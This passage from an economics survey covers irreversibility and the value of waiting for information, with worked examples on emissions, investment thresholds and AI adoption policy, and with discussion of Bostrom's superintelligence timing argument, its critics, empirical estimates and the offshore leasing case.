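They then added an irreversibility constraint. Later consumption can't be negative, so society can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. When P ≥ 2A, the constraint strengthens the case for prevention under the same assumptions about utility or risk. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, news that could shift an even chance to 70–30 reduced today's consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. With γ = 2, the constraint and the wealth effect worked against each other. Making the news slightly more informative lowered consumption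 in one part of the range and raised it in another.

### The case that the effect is more general

Narain and colleagues replied that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than this literature suggests. They argued that the conditions given by Freixas and Laffont and by Gollier and colleagues are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may still hold in a particular problem that does not meet them.

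The disagreement is partly about what the conditions are meant to guarantee. In a given problem, better information may well reduce today's commitment even if Epstein's condition is not met. But Epstein also showed that if the slope of W is neither concave nor convex, better information will reduce the commitment for some combinations of initial beliefs and news sources and increase it for others. A rule that works for every kind of news therefore needs the condition. If the slope is convex, better information cannot reduce the commitment.

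In their second argument, Narain and colleagues measure a firm's flexibility by the range of output it can produce later. They apply this measure to Epstein's example of a firm that orders machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after it learns more. If workers can easily replace machines, a small stock of machinery gives the wider range, and better information leads the firm to order less. If they can't, a large stock gives the wider range, and better information leads the firm to order more. Although this varying effect on orders looks like a failure of the irreversibility effect, better information moves the firm toward the more flexible choice in both cases.

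This is a good defense of the idea that learning favors flexibility, at least for this firm, but it doesn't support the idea that learning favors smaller irreversible commitments. When machines and workers are poor substitutes, the firm should respond to the prospect of new information by buying more machinery, even though it can't sell the machinery later. A rule that penalized irreversible purchases would discourage the choice that keeps the firm's options open.

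Narain and colleagues accept that the effect fails in two cases, which they consider unusual. One is the wave-shaped payoff in Freixas and Laffont's example. The other is a savings problem from Epstein's paper, in which a person divides wealth among three periods. Consumption today is irreversible because spent wealth can't be invested later. The return on savings in the second period is uncertain, and the person will learn more about it before deciding how much to keep invested.

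With power utility, γ determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how unwilling they are to shift consumption between periods. People who expect to learn save more now, to take advantage of what they learn, only if γ is less than 1. If γ is greater than 1, they care a great deal about keeping consumption steady, so they consume more today because the information will make them better off later. In simulations that separated the two traits, Narain and colleagues found that learning reduced savings only when people were relatively unwilling to shift consumption, whatever their attitude to risk.

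These failures are probably less unusual than has been suggested. Most of the range of estimates that Gollier and colleagues report for γ lies above 1. The first emissions case is also a different kind of failure, because learning raises today's irreversible commitment even though payoffs have a single peak, society is risk-neutral, and benefits are summed over time.

### When information can do harm

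In the cases discussed so far, better information has never made the decision-maker worse off, even when it changed how much they should commit. Kirk (2026) argues in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* that better information can do harm when several people respond to the same news and their responses can cause a permanent collapse. His examples include bankruptcies, sovereign defaults and revolts.

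Suppose that depositors will all withdraw their money if they think their bank has less than a 50 percent chance of being sound, and that a run would destroy even a sound bank. If they currently put the chance at 60 percent and learn nothing more, the bank survives. An audit that reveals the truth has a 40 percent chance of causing a run, so it reduces the bank's chance of survival from 100 percent to 60 percent.

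The argument needs several assumptions:

- The failure must be permanent.
- People's behavior must change abruptly when their beliefs cross a threshold, and the change must make failure much more likely.
- The information must be public, so that nobody can prevent the others from acting on it.
- The measure of success must be survival. Closing an unsound bank may be better for its depositors than keeping it open.

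The effect of an audit also depends on what depositors believe beforehand. If they think there is only a 40 percent chance that the bank is sound, they will run unless they learn more, and an audit raises the bank's chance of survival from zero to 40 percent. Kirk's claim that information reduces survival on both sides of the threshold relies on an error in the proof, which treats a kink where the slope increases as concave when it is convex.

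His claim that transparency can rule out every stable outcome is also unproven. In the two-player game he uses to establish it, a player who continues never earns less than one who withdraws, so both players can continue forever in equilibrium, no matter how precise their information is.

Kirk's argument is consistent with the result that QOV is never negative. A single decision-maker can ignore unwelcome news, but a group of depositors usually can't agree to do so. Kirk also applies his argument to a colonial government that controls both taxes and what it learns about the risk of revolt. Better information might lead that government to take more risks and lose the colony sooner, but it could not reduce the government's own expected payoff. For public policy, the argument is best read as a warning about how an agency releases information during a crisis. It gives little reason to avoid learning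 before an irreversible decision.

### A penalty on every irreversible policy

If a government adds the same penalty to the cost of every irreversible policy, it adjusts the cost of an all-or-nothing policy in the right direction, provided that new information will arrive with time alone. But the penalty will usually be too large or too small, because quasi-option value differs from one policy to the next. The balance can also shift toward acting sooner if the government can learn only by carrying out some of the policy, or if waiting itself causes irreversible losses.

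For a policy of adjustable size, the penalty may reduce the policy when the prospect of learning justifies increasing it. In the first emissions case, a society should emit half a unit today if it expects to learn θ, but only a third of a unit if it expects no news. If it expects to learn θ, a penalty large enough to hold it to a third of a unit would reduce its expected welfare by about 4 percent. An agency can avoid this mistake by asking whether a larger commitment today would make the expected news more or less useful. If the agency can't tell, the prospect of learning gives it no reason to adjust the policy's size either way.

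Gollier and colleagues suggest another possible reason for a strict rule: the precautionary principle could protect the public from opportunistic officials whom it can't fully monitor. *The irreversibility effect and agency conflicts* (2013) finds that the irreversibility effect arises in more circumstances when a principal and a better-informed agent have a conflict of interest than when they don't. This supports more caution when a regulator has to rely on a company's own account of a project, but it doesn't support the same penalty for every irreversible policy.

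## What waiting costs and what only acting can teach

Waiting often risks losing the chance to act, though the discussion so far has assumed that it only delays action. A species may die out while an agency studies whether to protect its habitat, and a government that shelves a project may never again have the money or the votes for it. A decision-maker may also learn nothing by waiting if the only way to find out what a policy does is to try part of it.

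A chance of losing the option lowers the value of waiting proportionally. For the project that pays 4 or 0, with β = 0.9, building now is worth 1 and waiting for the news is worth 1.35. A 10 percent chance that nobody will be able to build later lowers the 1.35 by 10 percent. Waiting is still better as long as the chance is below about 26 percent.

### Emissions and sunk abatement

Both emitting carbon dioxide and cutting emissions are hard to reverse. The gas is difficult to remove from the atmosphere, and society can't recover money spent on abatement, such as the cost of replacing coal plants long before they wear out. The economist Charles Kolstad analyzed both problems in his 1996 paper *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities*. If society expects to learn how harmful warming is, the permanence of emissions is a reason to emit less now, while the permanence of abatement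 spending is a reason to spend less now.

The permanence of emissions affects today's choice only if bad news could make society want negative emissions. Otherwise, society can make up for today's emissions by cutting more deeply later. It cannot recover money already spent on abatement, so good news would leave it with equipment it would rather not have bought. In Kolstad's simulations of the world economy, sunk spending had the stronger effect, so the prospect of learning favored less abatement at first.

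The earlier emissions example can show both effects. In its first case, emissions were either harmless or very harmful, and society could abandon today's cuts at no cost. Suppose instead that cuts are permanent, so that later emissions can't exceed today's. The table gives the best level of emissions today for a society that will learn how harmful emissions are before it chooses again. A society that expects to learn nothing new emits 0.33 in every row.

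| What society can undo later | Best emissions today |
|---|---|
| Both its cuts and its emissions | 0.50 |
| Its cuts only | 0.50 |
| Its emissions only | 0.64 |
| Neither | 0.60 |

When emissions cuts are permanent, the best level of emissions today rises from 0.50 to 0.64, because society wants to avoid being stuck with cuts that prove unnecessary. Also ruling out the removal of past emissions lowers it only to 0.60.

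The balance is reversed in the second case, where today's emissions are especially useful. Society emits much less later whatever it learns, so it never regrets its early cuts, and making them permanent makes no difference. The prospect of learning still lowers today's emissions slightly. The same would apply to the real climate if there were a serious chance of discovering that past emissions had already been too high.

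### When a small step teaches more than waiting

Quasi-option value is usually calculated for information that arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann also considered what they called dependent learning, in which the information depends on how much the decision-maker develops. An oil company, for instance, may have to drill a well to find out how much oil a field contains.

If learning comes only from acting, a decision-maker who holds back completely learns nothing, and QOV is zero. Carrying out the whole project would reveal the answer but leave nothing to decide. The best choice may be to carry out a small part of the project, even if that part is irreversible. Some economists call the gain from doing so the testing value.

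Take the project that costs 1 and pays 1.5 or 0, which fails the now-or-never test with an NPV of −0.25. Suppose that waiting reveals nothing, but that the decision-maker can build a tenth of the project, at a tenth of the cost and payoff, and learn from it whether the rest will pay. With β = 0.9:

- The pilot has an expected loss of 0.025.
- Half the time, it leads the decision-maker to build the other nine-tenths next period. That gains 0.45, which is worth 0.2025 today after allowing for the delay and the even chance.

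The pilot is therefore worth 0.1775 overall. Doing nothing is worth 0 and building everything is worth −0.25, so the small irreversible step is the best choice.

If the same news were certain to arrive with time alone, waiting would be worth 0.225, and the pilot would be a mistake. If the news might not arrive, waiting would be better than the pilot only if the chance of getting it exceeded about 79 percent. Doing nothing would also be better than the pilot if the decision-maker had to build more than about 47 percent of the project to learn the answer.

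All of this assumes that a tenth of the project can do only a tenth of the harm. That is reasonable for a factory or a road, but not for the release of an organism that can spread by itself.

### Gradual adoption when time reveals the danger

Economists have recently applied these ideas to artificial intelligence and other risky new technologies. They reach different conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about where the information comes from.

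Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that information about a technology's risk comes from time alone. In their model, a new technology can replace an old one in every sector of the economy, and the new one's productivity grows faster. But it may lead to a disaster, after which it does continuing damage in the sectors that use it. Each of those sectors has some probability of being unable to switch back. If there is going to be a disaster, it is equally likely to happen in any year, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster therefore makes one seem less likely.

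In this model, a planner who wants to maximize expected output, net of damage, should adopt the technology in a sector only when

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g_O) + (D − N)/(r − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's current output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies. D is the yearly damage from using the new technology in that sector after a disaster, which grows along with N. The discount rate is r. The probability that a disaster is coming at all is μ, its yearly rate of arrival if it is coming is λ, and the probability that the sector can't switch back is η.

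The left side is the gain from using the new technology this year. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with it, which is the old technology's output that the sector gives up plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. As μ falls, the planner adopts the technology first in the sectors where it could do the least damage, then in more dangerous ones. Under reasonable conditions, adoption is slow at first and speeds up once a disaster seems unlikely.

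Surprisingly, the planner should sometimes wait longer to adopt a technology that improves faster. Suppose the new technology initially produces 50 percent more than the old one, a disaster would do damage worth twice the sector's output, and the old technology grows by 1 percent a year. Let r be 5 percent, μ initially 20 percent, λ 10 percent a year and η 50 percent. The planner should adopt the new technology after about four years if it grows by 2 percent a year, but after about nine and a half years if it grows by 4 percent.

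Permanent damage that grows with the technology is much worse when the technology grows quickly. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of about 33 if it grows by 2 percent a year and 100 if it grows by 4 percent. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so delaying it by a few years gives up a smaller share of them.

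The result holds only if the damage grows in proportion to productivity and exceeds the benefits. If the technology would still do more good than harm after a disaster, faster growth can justify faster adoption. The effect also takes time to appear, because faster growth raises the immediate benefits of adoption too.

Private firms will adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. If it can't tailor taxes this way, it may still do some good by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

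### Gradual adoption when only use reveals the danger

Some harms may appear only when many people use a technology. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but it may not be able to predict how study habits will change when every student has one. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) therefore assumes that society learns about harms by adopting the technology.

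In Gans's two-period model, full adoption of a technology brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and full adoption also does damage d, which is larger than b. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals x₁, the share of the economy that has adopted it. He compares adoption that society can fully reverse with adoption that it can't reverse at all.

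For irreversible adoption, a planner who will expand to full use unless harm appears has an expected payoff of

(x₁ + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b)x₁(1 − x₁)

The first part is the payoff without learning, and the second is the value of learning. With probability μx₁, harm appears in time, and the planner avoids extending the technology to the remaining 1 − x₁ of the economy. The value of learning is zero if nobody adopts the technology, because nobody learns anything, and also if everyone adopts it, because there is nothing left to decide.

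The table gives the best adoption rate in the first period when b = 1, d = 3 and β = 0.9. In the last column, adoption doesn't affect learning, and there is a 50 percent chance that testing will reveal any harm before the second period.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by acting, reversible | Learning by acting, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
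| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These figures follow from Gans's expressions for expected welfare. Some of the solved formulas in his manuscript, including the one for partial adoption, contain algebraic errors, but these errors don't affect the pattern.

At a 30 percent probability of harm, the planner would adopt the technology everywhere if no new information were coming. If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning more makes them more cautious. At 35 percent, the technology looks slightly worse than nothing, and the planner would reject it if they could learn nothing from adopting it. Because they can learn from it, they should adopt it in nearly half the economy, even though they can't undo that step. By 40 percent, the danger outweighs the value of what they would learn.

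The first step is large because of the assumption that the chance of detecting harm is proportional to use. If a trial in one city would reveal almost as much as adoption by half the country, the best first step would be much smaller. A regulator who wants to justify rapid adoption as a way of learning should therefore be able to say what a small trial would miss.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

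In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both learning by waiting and learning by acting. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or harmful. Both further scaling and the passage of time may reveal which, and the two can interact. For example, a side effect might appear only after enough people have used a product for several years.

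The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. But it bears less of the harm than society does, or takes more of the gains, so it is too willing to take risks. A regulator could tax the technology to slow the firm down, but the right tax depends on what the firm knows and wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo instead look for the policy with the best worst-case result for society across all the preferences and sources of information the firm might have.

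The policy they find is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can scale in each period. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows, and changes the cap as it learns more. The firm can go slower and pays no tax. In the example with a 35 percent probability of harm, the policy would cap adoption at 46 percent in the first period. The regulator would then remove the cap if no harm had appeared and keep it at 46 percent otherwise.

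The proof has two steps. First, if the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator's own best path, so no policy can guarantee more than that. Second, the speed limit guarantees that much, because the firm can depart from the path only by going slower. A firm that is too eager to scale will slow down only if it expects to gain by keeping its options open. Society has even more to lose from a harmful technology, so the firm's caution can only help society.

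Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it partway through. A policy that requires a regulator to keep an outdated promise is less credible, because the firm may expect the regulator to back down.

This is a strong argument for the form of the policy, but to decide how low to set the cap, a regulator still needs to estimate the probability of harm, its size and what each further step would reveal. Other policies could do better on average, because the guarantee covers only the worst case. The model also has only one firm, and a cap on one developer may achieve little if a rival can continue. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), when a leading AI developer pauses alone, a follower overtakes it after about 12 months.

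### Bostrom's argument about superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known recent argument that waiting can do too much harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares launching superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking, to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure the diseases and aging that kill most of them.

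He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07 percent a year, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose that a launch would kill everyone with probability p. Launching now rather than never then raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any p below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the threshold falls to 33 percent.

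Bostrom's calculation counts only the interests of people alive today. He doesn't claim that this is the right moral view. He notes that his own 2003 work counted future people and reached a very different conclusion, that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

#### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of a later, safer launch. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe by a fixed percentage every year, while people continue to die at the present rate. It is best to launch once the probability has fallen to

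p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the current yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and s is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, s is about 0.105 and p* is about 19 percent. Society should then wait 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent, but only about eight months if it starts at 20 percent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for 49 combinations of initial risk and research progress. In 40 of them, the best delay is under ten years, and in many it is zero. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and research is slow but still useful. Bostrom chose the combinations to cover a wide range, including some extreme ones, so 40/49 is not the probability that a short delay is right.

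The results also depend heavily on discounting. If people value each later year of life 3 percent less than the year before, centuries of extra life are worth much less today. At that discount rate, only 33 of the 49 delays are under ten years, and some of the others last for centuries. By Bostrom's formula, the 97 percent threshold for launching now rather than never falls to about 44 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the threshold rises to about 72 percent.

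The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old or seriously ill gain less from a delay, because they may not live to see the launch. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favor an earlier date.

#### Postponement and learning

In this timing model, the risk falls over time on a schedule that everyone knows in advance. Nobody discovers that the technology is safer or more dangerous than expected, so a planner can choose the launch date today and never have reason to change it. The gain from a later launch comes from better safety rather than from learning, so QOV is zero. The same was true of the earlier project, which became more attractive because its cost fell from 3 to 1, without any new information.

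The schedule is a strong assumption. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as uncertain. In its model, the effect of a pause on total risk depends on when the pause starts and what share of the available effort goes into safety.

Bostrom adds learning in a later version of his model. Developers have built a system that is ready to launch, but they don't know which of seven values, ranging from 1 percent to 99 percent, is its initial risk. They run a test each time research has removed another 20 percent of the remaining risk, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

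The tests improve the expected outcome, but only slightly in Bostrom's figures, partly because he assumes infrequent, weak tests. He compares this outcome with that of the best fixed delay, so the difference measures the ordinary value of information, not quasi-option value.

Even a perfect test would justify only a short wait under Bostrom's original assumptions. Suppose that a launch is equally likely to be completely safe or to kill everyone, and that research can reveal which but can't change it. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Knowing the answer immediately would raise that to 720, because if the launch would be fatal, people could call it off and keep their remaining 40 years. But each year of waiting lowers life expectancy by about 17 years, so the test is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about 1.2 years.

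The test has little value because the model counts a catastrophe as the loss of only 40 years per person. With a 3 percent discount rate, the conclusion reverses. Launching now at even odds would be worse than never launching, and waiting for the test would be better than either, however long it took.

Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing before full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so in many of his scenarios the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years. This is learning by acting, because building the system produces the information. This approach works only if developers can build and study a dangerous system without losing control of it.

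#### A pause that never ends

Bostrom also warns that a temporary pause could become permanent if a government kept extending it or people came to see the technology as unacceptable. In the forum essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) adds that investors might leave and be hard to bring back.

In the example with even odds, waiting six months for a perfect test would raise life expectancy from 700 years to about 712. The pause would not be worthwhile if there were more than about a 1.7 percent chance that it would become permanent. This figure again depends on valuing a world without superintelligence at only 40 years per person.

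The danger also depends on who pauses. Bostrom considers it smallest when a leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He considers it larger for a government moratorium, and larger still for a strictly enforced international ban, which would leave nowhere for development to continue.

### Replies to Bostrom

The most important objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out future people. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that Bostrom's choice of what to study matters even if he doesn't endorse the result, because AI executives and policymakers may treat it as advice. A critic in the comments on the paper points out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality.

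Bostrom answers that a plausible moral view may have several parts, and that it is useful to work out what each implies. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. His critic replies that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic seems right, and even a modest concern for future people could change the result. In the even-odds example, if people valued humanity's survival as much as another 100 years of their own lives, the longest worthwhile wait for a perfect test would rise from about 1.2 years to more than four.

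In the same comments, Jan Kulveit raises a second objection, that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They may want their children to be happy, or the world not to end. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since people who want more time for their grandchildren also want their parents to be saved soon. That argument doesn't cover a wish for humanity to continue.

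Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk. In reply to a similar comment, Bostrom said that one can analyze the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but a person who would accept a risk for themselves may still object to a company imposing it on everyone.

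The arithmetic can also support choices few people would accept. Bostrom notes that p can stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would then be acceptable under the go-or-never rule, as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Other commenters add that a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if a few people used the technology to dominate everyone else permanently. The model doesn't include such an outcome, and adding one would lower the acceptable risk.

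Some commenters argue that society could make waiting less harmful by investing in longevity medicine or in cryonics, which means preserving bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agrees that progress in either would justify a longer delay, though he doubts that many people would choose cryonics. In his model, waiting 50 years for a much safer launch might make sense if people were confident that deaths from aging would soon fall by 90 percent.

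## How large the premium has been found to be

Most estimates of the irreversibility premium come from business investment, where market prices show how much a project's value changes from year to year. With typical figures, a firm should wait to invest until a project is worth twice its cost. Economists have made far fewer estimates for public decisions, and these often depend on assumed probabilities, as Bostrom's do.

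### The investment threshold

Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel derived the usual rule in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), and Dixit and Pindyck's book made it widely known. In the paper's model, a firm can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost, C, at any time for a project that is then worth V. V changes by a random percentage each year, and its past changes don't help predict later ones.

Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, explain the rule as a trade-off. A firm that holds out for a higher V gains more when it invests, but it will probably wait longer, so the gain is worth less today. The best value to wait for is

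V* = C × ε/(ε − 1)

where ε is the solution greater than 1 of

½σ²ε(ε − 1) + (r − δ)ε − r = 0

- r is the discount rate.
- δ is the payout rate, which is the yearly benefit of having the project in place as a share of its value. The firm gives this up while it waits.
- σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V. On average, V grows at the rate r − δ.
- ε measures the cost of holding out. If the firm raises its target by 1 percent, a dollar received when V reaches the target is worth about ε percent less today.

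Suppose r and δ are both 4 percent and σ is 20 percent. The equation becomes 0.02ε(ε − 1) = 0.04, so ε is 2 and V* is 2C. If the project costs $1 million and is now worth $1 million, a plan to invest when its value reaches $2 million gains $1 million at some later date, which is worth $250,000 today. A plan to invest at $1.5 million or at $3 million is worth about $222,000.

At a discount rate of 4 percent, the firm should invest only if the project is worth at least the multiple of its cost shown in the table.

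| Volatility | Payout rate 2% | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

In the first column, the multiple is 2.0 even without uncertainty. With a payout rate of 2 percent, the project's value grows by 2 percent a year, so waiting is worthwhile even if nobody learns anything. In the last column, the firm gives up so much by waiting that even a volatility of 40 percent raises the multiple only to 2.3. A public policy that provides much of its benefit right away has a high payout rate, so it needs only a small premium.

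The multiple also doesn't measure QOV. When the multiple is 2, a project worth exactly its cost has an SOV of zero and a QOV of a quarter of its cost. If the project is worth 1.5 times its cost, the premium is about 0.56 times the cost, of which QOV accounts for 0.06 and SOV for 0.5. SOV is that large because a firm that expected no news could collect almost the whole NPV by investing a moment later. When the project is worth twice its cost, QOV is zero and further news is no longer worth waiting for.

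All of these figures assume that V has no usual level that it tends to return to. Dixit and colleagues also work out the rule for a project whose value has one. In one of their examples, the discount rate is 5 percent, the volatility is 20 percent and the usual value is 1. If such a project costs about 1.77, the firm should invest once its value reaches 2, which is 13 percent above cost. If the value had no usual level and no trend, the firm should wait until it was 86 percent above cost. The first threshold is lower because a high value is unlikely to last, so the firm has little reason to hold out for a higher one.

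### Whether people wait that long

Firms seem to wait before making decisions that are hard to reverse. Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that they invest only when the price of their product is well above its long-run average cost, and often keep a business open for long periods while it loses money. Both habits fit the theory, since closing a business can be as hard to reverse as opening one. But firms might also hold back because they can't borrow, or keep a failing business open because managers don't want to admit a mistake.

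A laboratory experiment can rule out some of these explanations because the experimenter sets the volatility and the cost, and so knows the best threshold. In *Learning to Wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) asked people to decide when to pay a fixed cost for an asset whose value changed randomly. The chance to invest could expire at any time. The best threshold was low for some participants and higher for others.

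Those with the low threshold invested close to it on average. The others invested too early, although those with higher thresholds did wait for higher values. With practice they waited longer, and by their last 20 decisions they were investing close to the best threshold.

People can make the opposite mistake when they have to give something up. In *Holding on for too long?*, Sandri, Schade, Musshoff and Odening (2010) asked entrepreneurs and other people when they would abandon a losing project. Most seemed to understand that waiting had value, but they held on even longer than they should have according to the theory.

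These results give some support to a formal rule for irreversible public decisions. The people who invested too early improved by facing the same kind of choice many times with quick feedback, but a government may decide only once whether to flood a particular valley, and it may not find out for decades whether it was right.

### Estimates for wild land, forests and water

Fisher and Hanemann's figure of $328 million for the wild corn tract in Mexico shows how an analyst can estimate QOV and how much the analyst has to assume. They started from published estimates of supply and demand for corn in the United States. In the best case, a new perennial variety would lower the price at which farmers start to supply corn from $1.97 a bushel to $1.25. This would be worth $6.82 billion a year to farmers and consumers.

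Fisher and Hanemann used hypothetical probabilities. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the tract would bring any benefit, and a 90 percent chance that developing it would bring some benefit, worth at most $7 billion. They admit to "cheating", since researchers had already found the plant, and suggest reading the figure as the quasi-option value in 1976, the year before the discovery.

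Their model can be solved again with other probabilities:

| Chance that preservation brings any benefit | QOV, $ million |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97 |
| 10% | 154 |
| 25% | 328 |
| 50% | 616 |

These figures also hold only if research is certain to settle the question before the second period. If the chance is only even, each figure is half as large. Fisher and Hanemann did not estimate the benefits of developing the tract right away, so we can't tell from their example whether a QOV of $328 million would have changed the decision.

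The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified keeping more of them. But the decision about how much to keep depended much more on how the analyst valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world, and on how quickly forest becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. A 1996 study gave a similar result.

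Similarly, Fisher and colleagues overturned the case for the Hells Canyon dam without allowing for any learning. An agency with a limited budget for analysis may therefore do better to spend it on measuring what the forest or canyon is worth than on calculating quasi-option value.

Surveys have produced much larger figures. The OECD guide describes one in which Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people what they would pay for cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The researchers estimated how much less people would pay now if they could instead wait a year and learn more about what the improvement was worth to them. This "commitment cost" was more than 75 percent of the average amount people were willing to pay.

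At Clear Lake, the value of waiting was a reason against an environmental improvement. In a survey about a coastal wetland in Sardinia, people paid a premium for more cautious projects when told there was more to learn about the wetland's scientific and cultural value.

Both surveys suggest that people care about keeping their options open, but 158 answers are too few to support a general figure. Respondents might also offer little because they distrust the plan or dislike being rushed. If people already allow for the value of waiting when they say what they would pay today, an analyst who subtracts quasi-option value counts it twice.

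### Why climate estimates can change sign

For climate policy, even the direction of the adjustment is uncertain. Ulph and Ulph found that learning usually favored smaller cuts today. *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, by Saphores and Carr, reports a more mixed result from a model in which a pollutant builds up and slowly decays, and society can pay once, at a time of its choosing, to cut emissions permanently.

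Pindyck found that when society was unsure how much harm a given amount of pollution would do, more uncertainty justified waiting longer to cut emissions. Saphores and Carr made the amount of pollution uncertain. They found that when this uncertainty was small, the permanence of pollution and the permanence of spending on cuts had opposing effects, and no simple rule held. When it was large enough, society should cut emissions immediately.

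The answer also depends on how fast damage grows. In one version of the model, the random changes in the stock of pollution are proportional to the stock. Damage rises with the stock raised to the power m. Expected damage is then finite only if

σ² < 2(r + mα)/(m(m − 1))

where σ is the yearly volatility of the stock and α is the share that decays each year. Saphores and Carr cite an average lifetime of 500 years for carbon dioxide, which makes α 0.2 percent. At a discount rate of 4 percent, expected damage is finite if the volatility is below about 21 percent when damage rises with the square of the stock. If damage rises with its cube, the limit is about 12 percent. Above the limit, the expected damage from continued emissions is infinite, and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits breaks down.

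Climate analysts can learn little from past temperatures and harvests about whether damage will rise with the square or the cube of a concentration that nobody has yet experienced, so they can do the option calculation correctly and still get the wrong sign.

### Official guidance

The OECD guide tells analysts to consider waiting whenever a decision is irreversible and more information is on the way. But it warns them not to add QOV to a project's benefits as though it were an environmental value like clean water or scenery. The guide quotes the economist Myrick Freeman and his co-authors, who call it a benefit of making better decisions. Measuring it requires comparing the best plan that uses later information with a plan that doesn't. An analyst who can make that comparison already knows the best plan, and so doesn't need a separate figure for QOV.

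This is a good argument against a standard premium that agencies could look up in a table, but the guide's definitions are less careful. Its formula subtracts the better of developing now and preserving forever from the value of waiting. The guide calls the result QOV, but in Traeger's terms it is real-option value when waiting is best. The guide also concludes that economists have recognized QOV and real-option value as the same, despite a note on how Traeger distinguishes them. An analyst who added SOV to the guide's figure for QOV would get the wrong premium.

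In the United States, the White House budget office's Circular A-4 (2003) gives similar advice to agencies that write regulations. It tells them to count the benefit of being able to delay a decision as a cost of acting immediately, if time will reduce the uncertainty and some costs are irreversible. It also tells them to analyze the harm that delay could do to health, safety and the environment. It does not give a figure for the benefit or the harm.

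### Offshore oil leasing

In 2015, an American court considered whether an agency had to quantify the value of waiting. Federal law requires the Interior Department to schedule its offshore oil and gas lease sales in five-year plans that best meet national energy needs. The Center for Sustainable Economy, an environmental group, challenged the plan for 2012 to 2017. Earlier rulings had required the department to quantify costs where it could. The group argued that information lost by leasing too soon was such a cost, and that economists knew how to measure it.

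In *Center for Sustainable Economy v. Jewell* (2015), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that delaying a decision to drill has "a tangible present economic benefit", because drilling may become safer and scientists may learn more about the harm it does. But it denied the Center's petition, holding that the Interior Department had done enough by discussing the value of waiting without quantifying it.

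The judges gave several reasons:

- The group had not put forward an established method for pricing the value of waiting in offshore leasing. It acknowledged that the oil industry had no settled practice of pricing what might be learned about environmental harm.
- The department would have had to predict progress in drilling, shipping, ocean science and alternative energy. It would also have had to assign probabilities to benefits and harms that nobody yet knew about.
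- The department had acted on its own assessment. It had scheduled the lease sales in the Chukchi and Beaufort Seas, off Alaska, late in the five years so that it could gather more information first.

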